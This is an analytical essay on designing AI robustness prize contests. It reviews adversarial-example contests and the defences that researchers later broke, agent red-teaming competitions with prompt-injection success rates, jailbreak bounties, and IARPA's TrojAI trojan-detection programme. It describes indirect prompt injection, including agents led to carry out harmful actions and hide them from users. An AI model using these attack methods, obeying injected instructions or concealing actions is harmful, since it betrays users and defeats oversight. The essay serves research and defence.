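| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst attack | All three attacks on every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 67 | 20 | 16 |
| Defence B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 22 |

Defence A has the higher average accuracy, but Defence B does better in the worst case. The average would be a fair guide if attackers picked their method at random, but an attacker who learns that Attack 3 works will use it every time, and Defence A will then be right only 20% of the time. Smugglers would probably learn this, because they can try more than once and talk to each other.

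The average also depends on who enters. If a second team submits a near copy of Attack 3, Defence A's average drops to 55% and Defence B wins, although neither defence has changed. A near copy of Attack 1 would instead extend Defence A's lead.

Even a defence's score under the strongest single attack overstates its robustness, because an attacker can use a different method on each image. The last column gives the share of images that would survive all three attacks if failures under each attack were independent. By that measure, Defence B's lead is now small. If its failures overlapped as little as possible, every image would fall to at least one attack and its score would be zero. The organisers should therefore record the result for every image under every attack, because the three averages don't show how much the failures overlap.

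Worst-case scoring creates an opening for sabotage. A team that enters on both sides could build an attack that beats every defence except its own. This would hardly matter if scores were averaged over a hundred attacks, but it could decide the contest under a worst-case rule. The simplest remedy is to require each team to enter only as an attacker or a defender.

### The 2017 contest

Google Brain received 107 defences, 91 attacks designed to cause any error, and 65 designed to cause a particular one. It ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its defence gave the right answer 95.3% of the time on average, but only 11.8% of the time against the most effective attack against it. The best worst-case score was 53.6%, from an entry that averaged 87.2% and finished 24th.

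Kurakin and colleagues calculated the worst cases after the contest, so entrants had not designed for them, and a different scoring rule would have produced different entries. The averages also look better than they should because they include the 65 attacks meant to cause a particular error, which is much harder than causing any error. Every one of those 65 attacks failed completely against at least one defence.

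The Tsinghua team trained a second network to clean up each image before it reached the classifier. Its paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reports that the team collected 14 kinds of attack for the training. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini tested the defence with full access to it. They reduced its accuracy to 0% with existing techniques, changing pixel values by at most 4 steps out of 255, the smallest limit in the contest. They note that another group had already found the defence ineffective.

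The winners had claimed protection only against attackers who don't know that the defence is there. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider the possibility, and that in their experience defences that fail under full access tend to fail under black-box access too. The contest correctly measured performance under its rules, but meeting those rules was easier than making a model secure.

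The runner-up resized and padded each image at random before passing it to an adversarially trained model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the same random resizing and padding on a model without adversarial training and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Their figure therefore doesn't show how the full entry would have done.

According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), most of the final defences built on the paper's hardened model, which the organisers had supplied as a baseline. The model by itself averaged 77.3% in the contest, with a worst case of 1.9%. Supplying a good baseline seems to have helped entrants, although it also meant that many defences probably shared weaknesses.

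### The 2018 challenge and TRADES

Brendel and colleagues thought the 2017 defenders had an easy job, because attackers who can't query a model have to guess what might fool it. Their own contest let an attack try up to 1,000 versions of each image on the model and see the resulting labels. They also scored a defence on each image by the smallest change that any of the five best attacks needed to fool it, so a defence couldn't make up for a weakness to one attack by resisting the others.

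They then took the median over all images, which made the measure less strict. A model could be fooled by imperceptible changes to almost half the images without lowering its median. Researchers may accept this because the median keeps a few unusual images from deciding the result, but an airport would not.

Another rule required each model to process every image without any memory of earlier ones. Brendel and colleagues wanted to stop models from memorising the original images and recognising the altered versions. But the rule also excludes blocking an account that has just submitted a thousand nearly identical images, which is a sensible defence for an online service. A sponsor that wants to protect such a service should allow this defence.

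Zhang and colleagues won first place out of about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to make changes 11.41% larger to fool the winning model than to fool the runner-up's. The total includes repeat entries, since a team could submit once a day. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* lists 156 and 1,981, apparently the numbers of participants and submissions, which would mean about 13 submissions per participant.

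The winning entry used a method that Zhang and colleagues call TRADES. They divide a model's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that an allowed change would push across the line between two labels. During training, the method looks for the allowed change to each image that most alters the model's output. It then adjusts the model to label the original image correctly and to give similar outputs for the original and changed images. A single setting determines how much accuracy on unchanged images to give up to make those outputs more similar.

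Zhang and colleagues report that their defence, TRADES, kept about 57% accuracy under white-box attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with at most 47% for the defences that Athalye and colleagues had reviewed. TRADES later fell to about 53% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests published defences with a standard set of attacks. This drop was small compared with that of the 2017 winner, whose accuracy had collapsed.

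### A prize for surviving ninety days

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, went much further. In their contest, a model had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, and it could abstain. Attackers had the source code and the weights, and could submit any picture as long as all the human judges agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake would eliminate a defence. Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days after a review board put a bounty on it, and the other half would go to attackers.

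The organisers planned to publish each week's attacks and to accept a new defence only if it withstood every attack already submitted. Both rules are worth copying because together they would have made the test harder over time without extra work by the organisers.

The 90-day rule can reward a bad defence that survives by luck. If attackers have a 10% chance each week of finding the flaw in a bad defence, it will survive 13 weeks about a quarter of the time. If the board puts bounties on ten equally bad defences, the chance that at least one survives is about 95%, and the sponsor then spends half its prize money on a defence that was only lucky. Raising the weekly chance to 30% cuts the 95% to about 9%, so the bounty has to be large enough to keep good attackers working on every defence.

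The full contest seems never to have opened, so nobody won the prize. The organisers had not given its size in their proposal. They wanted entrants to beat three fixed attacks first, as a warm-up. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against all three. In April 2020 the organisers were checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. As of December 2025, Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* listed September 2020 as the date of the latest change to the project's files.

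### How published defences failed

Most attacks on image models calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then alter the image in many small steps that increase the error. A defence can disrupt this calculation, for example by adding randomness, without making the model more robust. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong, until someone who knows how the defence works adapts the attack to get past it.

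Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder attacks that use gradients to find adversarial inputs. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each paper had chosen. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

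In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen later defences, almost all of which their inventors had already tested against adaptive attacks. All thirteen still lost much of their claimed accuracy. Often the inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. All but one team of inventors agreed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

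The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported rates near zero.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This is awkward for a contest organiser, but a standard set of attacks is still useful as a first filter. The most widely used is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes as a popular benchmark. It combines four attacks and has no settings to adjust, so a defender cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

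Small differences between attacks can change the winner. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, introduced AutoAttack and includes results for each attack in the ensemble. Under one attack, a defence from Alayrac and colleagues beats one from Carmon and colleagues by 62.0% to 60.6%. Under a stronger version of the same attack, the Carmon defence leads by 59.5% to 56.3%. A contest that ran only the weaker version would have given the prize to the wrong team.

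Leaderboards have the same problem. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) tested 45 of the top defences on RobustBench with new combinations of existing attacks, and in 29 of them found more weaknesses than the best previous evaluation had.

### Awarding money on a fixed date

A robustness score is an upper limit on how well a defence works, because new attacks can lower the score but no later result can raise it. A sponsor that pays the whole prize on the closing date therefore pays for the highest score the defence will ever have. Entries for the 2017 contest closed on 1 October, and the winning method's robustness score had fallen to 0% by the following April.

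The sponsor could pay part of the prize when the contest closes and the rest a year later if the defence still meets the standard. The general prize statute makes this fairly easy, because prize money doesn't expire. The published rules should define failure as a drop below a stated accuracy, since no current defence would pass if the rules allowed no errors. The sponsor would also have to pay people to attack the winning defence during that year.

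Entrants would want compensation for the wait. Suppose a $500,000 prize pays $200,000 at the close and $300,000 after a year, and a team thinks its defence has a 40% chance of lasting. If the team wins, it can expect $320,000, and it may need the money before the year is up. The delay also causes a problem under S. 3336, because if the competition ends when entries close, the report to Congress would be due before anybody knew whether the defence would last.

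A mathematical guarantee would avoid the delay. Some defences have a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, and if the proof is correct, no later attack can overturn it. At present the guaranteed size is usually smaller than a change people could see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, and these defences need a lot of computing power. A separate award for the largest guarantee at a stated accuracy would still be one of the few robustness prizes a sponsor could safely pay on the closing date.

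Researchers who break defences may also set a higher standard than a buyer needs. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing because they wanted to know whether an attack was possible, not how many resources it would take. An airport might gladly pay for a defence that would take a specialist six months to break if a smuggler could break its current one in an evening. Organisers could score entries by the time and number of attempts that skilled attackers need. That figure will also fall as attackers share their tools, but the sponsor would at least expect the defence it paid for to weaken.

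### Government and company contests

In its Robust AI Grand Challenge, Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, asks researchers to build vision systems for self-driving vehicles that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack. The systems have to detect objects, judge depth and divide a scene into its parts. Singapore's defence ministry and its research laboratories helped to organise the challenge and based its threat model on physical attacks, which are closer to real use than edits to an image's pixels.

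The target is easier for less accurate models to meet, a flaw that prize organisers should avoid. It requires a model to keep 80% of its ordinary accuracy under attack, so a model that is right 90% of the time on ordinary images must reach 72%, while one that is right 60% of the time needs only 48%. A model that always gives the same answer meets the target because attacks can't change its accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy on ordinary images as well would make the target sound.

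Despite its name, the challenge is a research grant. It offered three teams from local universities and research institutes up to S$4 million each over three years, and each deserving team could receive up to S$5 million more over another two. The first stage alone could cost about as much as S. 3336 would authorise for both its competitions. That is a realistic budget for teams that need vehicles and physical trials, which suggests that the bill would fund only limited work on a similar problem.

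AI Singapore also helped organise the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs, which began in 2024. The first track was for automated methods of getting language models to give forbidden answers, and the second was for defences that would work on any model. Running the attack track first gives the organisers new attacks to test defences against. But it also lets defenders prepare for attacks they already know about, so the attackers need another turn after the defences are submitted.

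The nearest American precedent for S. 3336 is a pair of linked prize challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies. The United States and Britain ran them in 2022 and 2023, with about $1.6 million in prizes. Teams wrote a proposal, then built a system that lets several organisations, such as banks looking for fraud, train a model together without showing each other their records. Red teams then tried to extract private information from the finalists' systems, and their results helped decide the ranking.

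This sequence closely matches the three optional phases of the bill's robustness competition. NIST and NSF ran the American side, so the Secretary could ask both for advice based on experience. The bill's definition of robustness also includes privacy. But the red teams had only one phase to find weaknesses, so a system that survived had been tested for much less time than the published defences that failed years later.

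In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge of 2025, five university teams hardened AI coding assistants and five others attacked them in conversations of several turns. The teams met in a series of tournaments over about six months, and both sides could improve between tournaments. Amazon also measured how useful each assistant remained, so a defending team couldn't win by refusing every request. A team from the University of Illinois won for defence and one from Purdue University won for attack.

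Amazon chose the ten teams in advance and gave each $250,000 to take part. Each of the two winners received another $250,000, and each runner-up received $100,000. The total was $3.2 million, excluding the costs of computing and staff, which is more than S. 3336 would authorise in an average year. Homeland Security could afford this format only with fewer teams or smaller payments. Still, the format is the best available model for a contest about AI assistants, because the attackers respond to the defences they face.

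### Which methods others adopted

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the attack that won both attack tracks in 2017. That attack became a standard way to test models that an attacker can't see inside. TRADES became a standard way to train robust image models, and researchers often compare new training methods with it. A version of TRADES was on the leaderboard of the bird-or-bicycle warm-up by January 2019.

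The 2017 winning defence is now mostly an example of how defences fail. The rules probably explain why that year's attacks proved more useful than its defences. Attackers had to fool models they couldn't inspect, a problem real attackers also face, so a good attack was useful outside the contest. Defenders had to resist only attackers who knew nothing about their models. In 2018 attackers could at least probe each model, and later researchers could not fully break the winning defence.

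The contests may not have produced these methods. Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from a theory of how accuracy and robustness conflict, and might well have published it without a contest. Winning probably brought it more attention, as medals did for Victorian reaping machines.

The later contests have had less visible effect so far. The Illinois team publicly released its training method and code as PurpCode, but it is too recent to judge. NIST and its British partners published a series of articles on what they learned from the privacy challenges, though there is little public evidence that banks or health agencies adopted the winning systems. No published result measured against Singapore's 80% target had surfaced by early December 2026.

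Open code let others use the methods that lasted and find the flaws in those that didn't. Athalye and Carlini could test the 2017 winner because the team had released its code and trained models. The 2018 organisers made open code a condition of final scoring. A government organiser should put the same condition in the public notice, even if it deters a few companies with products to sell.

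## Paying the public to find weaknesses in AI models

A sponsor can also leave out the defence prize and pay only for attacks. Since attackers need little equipment, a red-teaming competition is probably the cheapest contest that S. 3336 would allow. Governments have already helped run several. Sponsors get working attacks and estimates of how often attacks succeed, but the estimates are easy to misread.

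### How a contest runs

Most recent contests test agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser. The organisers list target behaviours, which are things an agent should never do. In one example, the agent acts as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant must get it to reveal someone else's records. The patients and tools are simulated, so a successful attack harms nobody.

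An entrant picks a behaviour and a model, types an attack and sees the response at once. The organisers hide the models' names so that entrants can't target a developer they dislike or a model they know to be weak. In one contest they gave every entrant a different set of false names, sorted alphabetically, because people tend to start at the top of a list.

In a direct attack, the entrant acts as the user and tries to get the agent to break its rules. In an indirect attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. An agency should worry more about indirect attacks, because anyone who can send it an email can try one.

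*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the largest of these contests was judged. A program could check an agent's actions, such as whether an AI clerk had looked up the wrong patient. Where success depended on what the agent wrote, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Entrants could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at Britain's AI Security Institute.

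Entrants appeal when the judges miss a success, but they have no reason to report one they didn't deserve, so the remaining errors probably inflate the count of successes. Zou and colleagues found some of these undeserved successes by hand. In one case, an entrant had to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times.

The payment rules affect what entrants look for. If organisers pay for every success, an entrant who finds one good attack will keep reusing it. A bonus for the first success on each combination of model and behaviour encourages entrants to try combinations that no one has yet broken. A smaller contest run by Nasr and colleagues had a top prize of $8,000. It also offered $200 per challenge for the shortest successful attack, and a rival could take that money by finding a shorter one.

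### The 2025 AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, ran the challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, helped calibrate the automated judges and ruled on appeals. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was a co-judge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed prize money.

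Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to produce 44 target behaviours, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 entrants shared $171,800, which is less than $3 per success before running costs. Many of the successes were near copies of one another, so the price of a new attack was higher. The top five entrants each finished with 924 different breaks, probably the maximum, since 44 behaviours on 21 models makes 924. Because they tied, the organisers had to rank them by speed.

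The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 1.47% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's robustness and its size or general ability. The seven models kept anonymous at their developers' request all finished ninth or lower. A government sponsor that wants to inform buyers should require developers to agree before the contest starts that results will be published under their models' names.

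### One contest, several success rates

Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% overall. But the totals in Gray Swan's table are 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%.

The paper doesn't give the denominator for its 12.7% success rate. If the rate pools all the successes, the denominator must have been about 490,000, a little over a quarter of the chats. It was most likely the number of attacks that entrants submitted for judging. In a later contest on the same platform, which published both totals, entrants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the attempts and 12.8% of the submissions. These rates are very close to the 3.5% and 12.7% from 2025, so the 12.7% was probably also a share of submissions. It could instead be an average of separate rates for each behaviour, which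 could differ from the pooled rate.

Entrants see the agent's response before they decide whether to submit, so they leave out most attempts that obviously failed. The success rate per submission therefore reflects how well entrants recognise a success more than how vulnerable the model is.

| What the 2025 figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successes among all chats | 3.5% |
| Zou and colleagues' overall rate, probably successes among judged submissions | 12.7% |
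| The same rate for indirect attacks only | 27.1% |
| Behaviours that entrants elicited at least once | 100% |

The overall rate also depends on the mix of direct and indirect attacks. If 12.7% is a simple pooled rate, indirect attacks made up about a third of those counted. With an even split, the same models and entrants would have produced an overall rate of 16.4%. Organisers should report the two rates separately. The gap between them appears in all three categories of behaviour that included both kinds of attack, so the choice of tasks doesn't fully explain it. For forbidden actions, such as deleting a user's calendar, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones.

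### Thirteen models in 2026

The later contest used only indirect attacks and a stricter definition of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user did not reveal it. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email about a contract as read, then leave it out of its summary of the inbox.

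All 13 models failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants elicited all 37 behaviours in the main rounds from Gemini, but only 13 from Opus. Attempts against Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, about twice the rate when it used ordinary software tools.

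Counting only attempts in which the final reply also hid the harmful action lowers these figures considerably. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in just over half of those, which gives 8.5%. For an agency concerned about leaked files, 16% is the more useful figure, because telling the user about a leak afterwards does not undo it.

More capable models were slightly more robust, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded against Kimi 4.8% of the time, little more than half their rate against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more for robustness than the model's ability. A buyer therefore can't assume that the best model on other tests is also the safest.

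The AI Security Institute also sponsored this contest, advised on the scenarios and scoring, and received all the data. CAISI had a similar role but was not named as a sponsor. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the Center contributed to the analysis and will use the attack data to improve its own tests. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. This looks like a good bargain for an agency with a small budget, since CAISI got a large set of new attacks by contributing expertise to a contest that others were paying for.

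The rates have wider margins of error than the size of the contest suggests. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so much of the data reflects the habits of a few dozen attackers. With 464 people averaging 585 attempts each, a correlation of only 0.01 between one person's attempts would make the margins about two and a half times as wide as they would be for independent attempts, by the correction used earlier for the trojan contest. The difference between 0.5% and 8.5% would still be clear, but a difference between 1.0% and 1.3% might not be.

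Dziemian and colleagues make too strong a claim when they call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since better attackers may turn up. Their reasoning is that entrants saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and faced models without the extra filters that companies often add. OpenAI later trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and tested it on a replica of the contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI reported this result itself, and the target was one of its own models, GPT-5.1, but it suggests that a contest between people can miss many successful attacks.

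### What persistence adds

Even a low success rate may give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for competing research teams also applies here. At a 5% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. At 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, it would still be 39%, and 139 attempts would give a better than even chance.

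Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is 5%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success, because the attack never works on half of the tasks.

The results for Opus show this pattern. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 324 for each of the 37 behaviours. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 behaviours, but they broke 13. Part of the difference is because they didn't spread their attempts evenly, but some behaviours were probably much harder to elicit than the average implies.

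Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can see what went wrong and change the next attempt. She can also reuse an attack that works, for example by sending the same malicious email to a thousand offices. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Opus, a first success therefore raised an attacker's chance on the next attempt from about one in 200 to about one in two.

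To measure what experienced attackers could do with a stock of proven attacks, Zou and colleagues tried 4,700 of the best from the 2025 contest on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour elicited between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour elicited close to 100% on most models.

A defender can also respond, for instance by blocking an account after several suspicious messages, but the formula and most contests leave this out. Organisers can avoid the formula by using data they already have to report the share of behaviours that a typical entrant elicits within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A buyer can then compare those figures with the number of attempts that her own system would allow.

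### Washington's contests

In August 2023 the White House backed a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. WHYY's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* quotes Arati Prabhakar, then the President's science adviser, who liked that the exercise was structured and independent and drew people from different backgrounds. She argued that an AI system's output depends on what people ask it, so the choice of attackers affects which faults are found.

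The tasks went well beyond security. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists challenges such as getting a model to recommend bad password habits or explain how to spy on someone, and matches each to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This breadth suited a public event whose sponsors were worried about bias as well as security breaches. But it makes a single success rate almost meaningless, because bad password advice and a leaked secret are very different failures.

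NIST supported a second public contest the following year. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reports that NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people across the country to look for flaws in AI office software, starting with an online round.

The 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for AI Forge, recommends a similar effort, an "AI hackathon" in which outsiders would test AI systems for vulnerabilities, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Breaking Defense reports that the Defense Department would coordinate it with Energy, Commerce, Homeland Security and other agencies.

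There was no known announcement by early December 2026 that the hackathon had taken place. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracked progress on the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54, and had work under way on nine. The other 33 could not be publicly verified. The review discusses many of the recommendations individually but does not mention the hackathon. Agencies may have held one privately, which would make sense for military systems but would do little to bring in outsiders.

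Homeland Security could combine the two projects by running the red-teaming phase of S. 3336 as the hackathon. The general prize statute would keep many foreign entrants from winning federal cash, whereas Gray Swan recruits attackers worldwide. CAISI's arrangement avoids this problem because the prize money was not federal.

### Developers' own bounties

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for a particular kind of flaw, usually in one company's product. It may have no ranking or closing date. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for attacks that defeated its safeguards across many dangerous subjects, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a single attack that got GPT-5 past its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. Smaller companies also offer bounties. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000* reports that Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first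 three people to compromise an agent protected by its new monitoring tool.

Bounties suit a company that wants to fix flaws in its own product. It can have the product tested as customers use it, learn of a flaw privately and fix it before it becomes public. But the company also decides what counts as a flaw and whether to publish it, so buyers can learn little from a bounty about how one product compares with another. An unclaimed bounty, like RSA's factoring prize, is weak evidence of security.

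The two formats are becoming more alike. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan, in which entrants attack several companies' agents as deployed. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 2026 study, in which the models ran without their usual filters. It also costs more. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge on 20 October 2026, seven and a half times the prize money of the contest behind that study.

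### Measurements, training data and harm

CAISI's main argument for these contests is that a fixed set of attacks goes out of date, while people competing for money keep thinking of new ones. For this reason, Gray Swan repeated its contest several times in 2026. On 1 December it launched a public tracker that draws on entrants' findings to compare models on 17 tests (Gray Swan, 2026).

The measurements are useful, but the organiser has a commercial interest in them. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan uses contest data to train the attack and filtering software it sells, and that its customers include the developers whose models it ranks. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These steps help, but a government that relied on the rankings to choose suppliers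 would want NIST or another independent body to repeat some of the tests.

There is less evidence that the attacks make good training data. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model at the time failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct attacks as its best model from four months earlier. But a machine generated those attacks, not contestants. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues saved from their contest, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of that improvement came from contest data.

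More attacks don't necessarily make better training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same small model separately on two collections of machine-made attacks. New attacks hijacked the model trained on 7,132 examples in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on 4,282 examples in up to 11. A gap that size could be chance, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four versions of the experiment. The researchers think the larger collection contained thousands of rewordings of a few attacks. A contest that pays for volume would have the same problem, so organisers should sort successful attacks by type and pay extra for new types.

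The same attacks can also be used to train models or to test them, but once a developer has trained its models on a set of attacks, a good score on that set shows only that the training worked. Organisers should withhold a random sample of the attacks from developers until the next generation of models has been tested.

The objection that contests produce few defences is mostly correct. Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions, but their contest paid no one to build one. A contest can at least show which existing defences hold. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event in which 217 active players faced 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some players may have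 run out of time or interest before reaching it, so the figures probably overstate what the extra layers achieved. A sponsor that wants new defences has to pay for them separately, as the contests between attackers and defenders do.

Contests can also spread harmful knowledge. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, so one leaked attack could endanger the customers of a dozen companies. Dziemian and colleagues therefore published only 95 attacks, all against an open-weight model and none effective against any closed model. They share the rest with developers and the two governments. This limits what the public can learn from the data, but entrants still know their own attacks and have had weeks of practice.

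Criminals would find many of the same weaknesses anyway, and developers can't fix the ones they don't know about. I think a contest to attack email assistants and similar agents is therefore worth the risk if the developers get the results quickly. The case for a contest is weaker when a successful attack produces something dangerous in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. Organisers can avoid that by hiding a harmless secret behind the same safeguards and paying entrants to extract it.

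A contest to fool airport scanners needs more caution than either. Replacing the software on thousands of scanners could take months, and in the meantime anyone who knew the winning attack could carry a knife through. Homeland Security should open the contest only to attackers it has vetted, and run it on scanners that are not in use at any airport.

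## Testing entries, running leaderboards and judging

A contest that pays for methods instead of attacks has to test every entry on cases the entrant has never seen. The American government did this for several years in TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme funded by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account of the programme.

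TrojAI gave research teams contracts, so it was not a pure prize. IARPA and the Army Research Office requested research proposals in 2019 and chose teams from those. ARM Inc., the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the chosen teams, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*. The contracts let them pay salaries and computing bills before they had any results.

Anyone outside IARPA's TrojAI program could submit to its public leaderboard, which NIST ran. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) invited outside researchers to try their methods there, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more engagement from the research community. Part of the reason may be that outsiders had to pay for their own work and compete against funded specialists. So although TrojAI is good evidence about how to test entries, it is weak evidence about whether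 a prize would attract them.

### Building the hidden models

The testing team, led by NIST, trained 19,264 models for the programme and planted trojans in about half of them. For most rounds it divided the models into three sets. Entrants received the training set, with each model labelled as clean or trojaned. NIST kept the test set on its own server and used it for the leaderboard. It withheld the holdout set to check whether entrants had fitted their software to the test set.

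Another 28,235 models were never used in a round, because they were not accurate enough or because NIST had trained more than it needed. An agency that budgets only for the models in the final test will therefore run short.

Much of the effort went into making sure that entries could succeed only by finding trojans. A detector may mistake a badly trained model's odd errors for a trojan, so NIST required the models to be highly accurate on ordinary inputs. It also trained each model from a different random starting point where it could. If all the models had begun as copies of one public model, an entrant could have subtracted the original weights and looked for trojans in what remained. NIST had to accept this weakness for language models, which were too expensive to train from scratch.

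### Running other people's software

Each team packaged its detector in a container, a single file holding a program and everything it needs to run, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server collected the container, ran it on the hidden models and posted the score. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours. NIST's *System Architecture* describes a 36-hour computing limit for each official run and a second queue where teams could check that their software worked.

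NIST withheld the test models from the teams, although sharing them would have been much less work for everyone. Researchers with access could have studied each model by hand, but the programme was meant to produce software that a buyer could run without a researcher's help. Access would also have shown entrants how the hidden trojans behaved.

The server ran each container in a separate virtual machine without a network connection, so that a detector could not send out the hidden models or look anything up. NIST did not inspect the code, but it required every team to name an institutional contact it could call if the software behaved strangely. This rule would not suit a contest that hopes to attract unaffiliated researchers, although organisers could verify their identities instead.

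NIST's analysts could still run the submitted containers after the rounds ended, and they later tested old detectors on newer models to see how well they transferred. They could not have done this if entrants had submitted only a list of answers. NIST's *License* lets staff use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments. A prize organiser should ask for permission to publish such results too, before anyone enters.

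### More than two dozen rounds

The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that classify reviews by sentiment, answer questions, find objects in pictures, play simple games or detect malware. The last rounds included language models. NIST (2023) says it assessed the difficulty after each round and adapted the next one.

NIST also gave entrants fewer labelled training models, going from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. Some late rounds supplied only one clean model and one with a trojan, which is closer to the situation of a user who has a single model to check.

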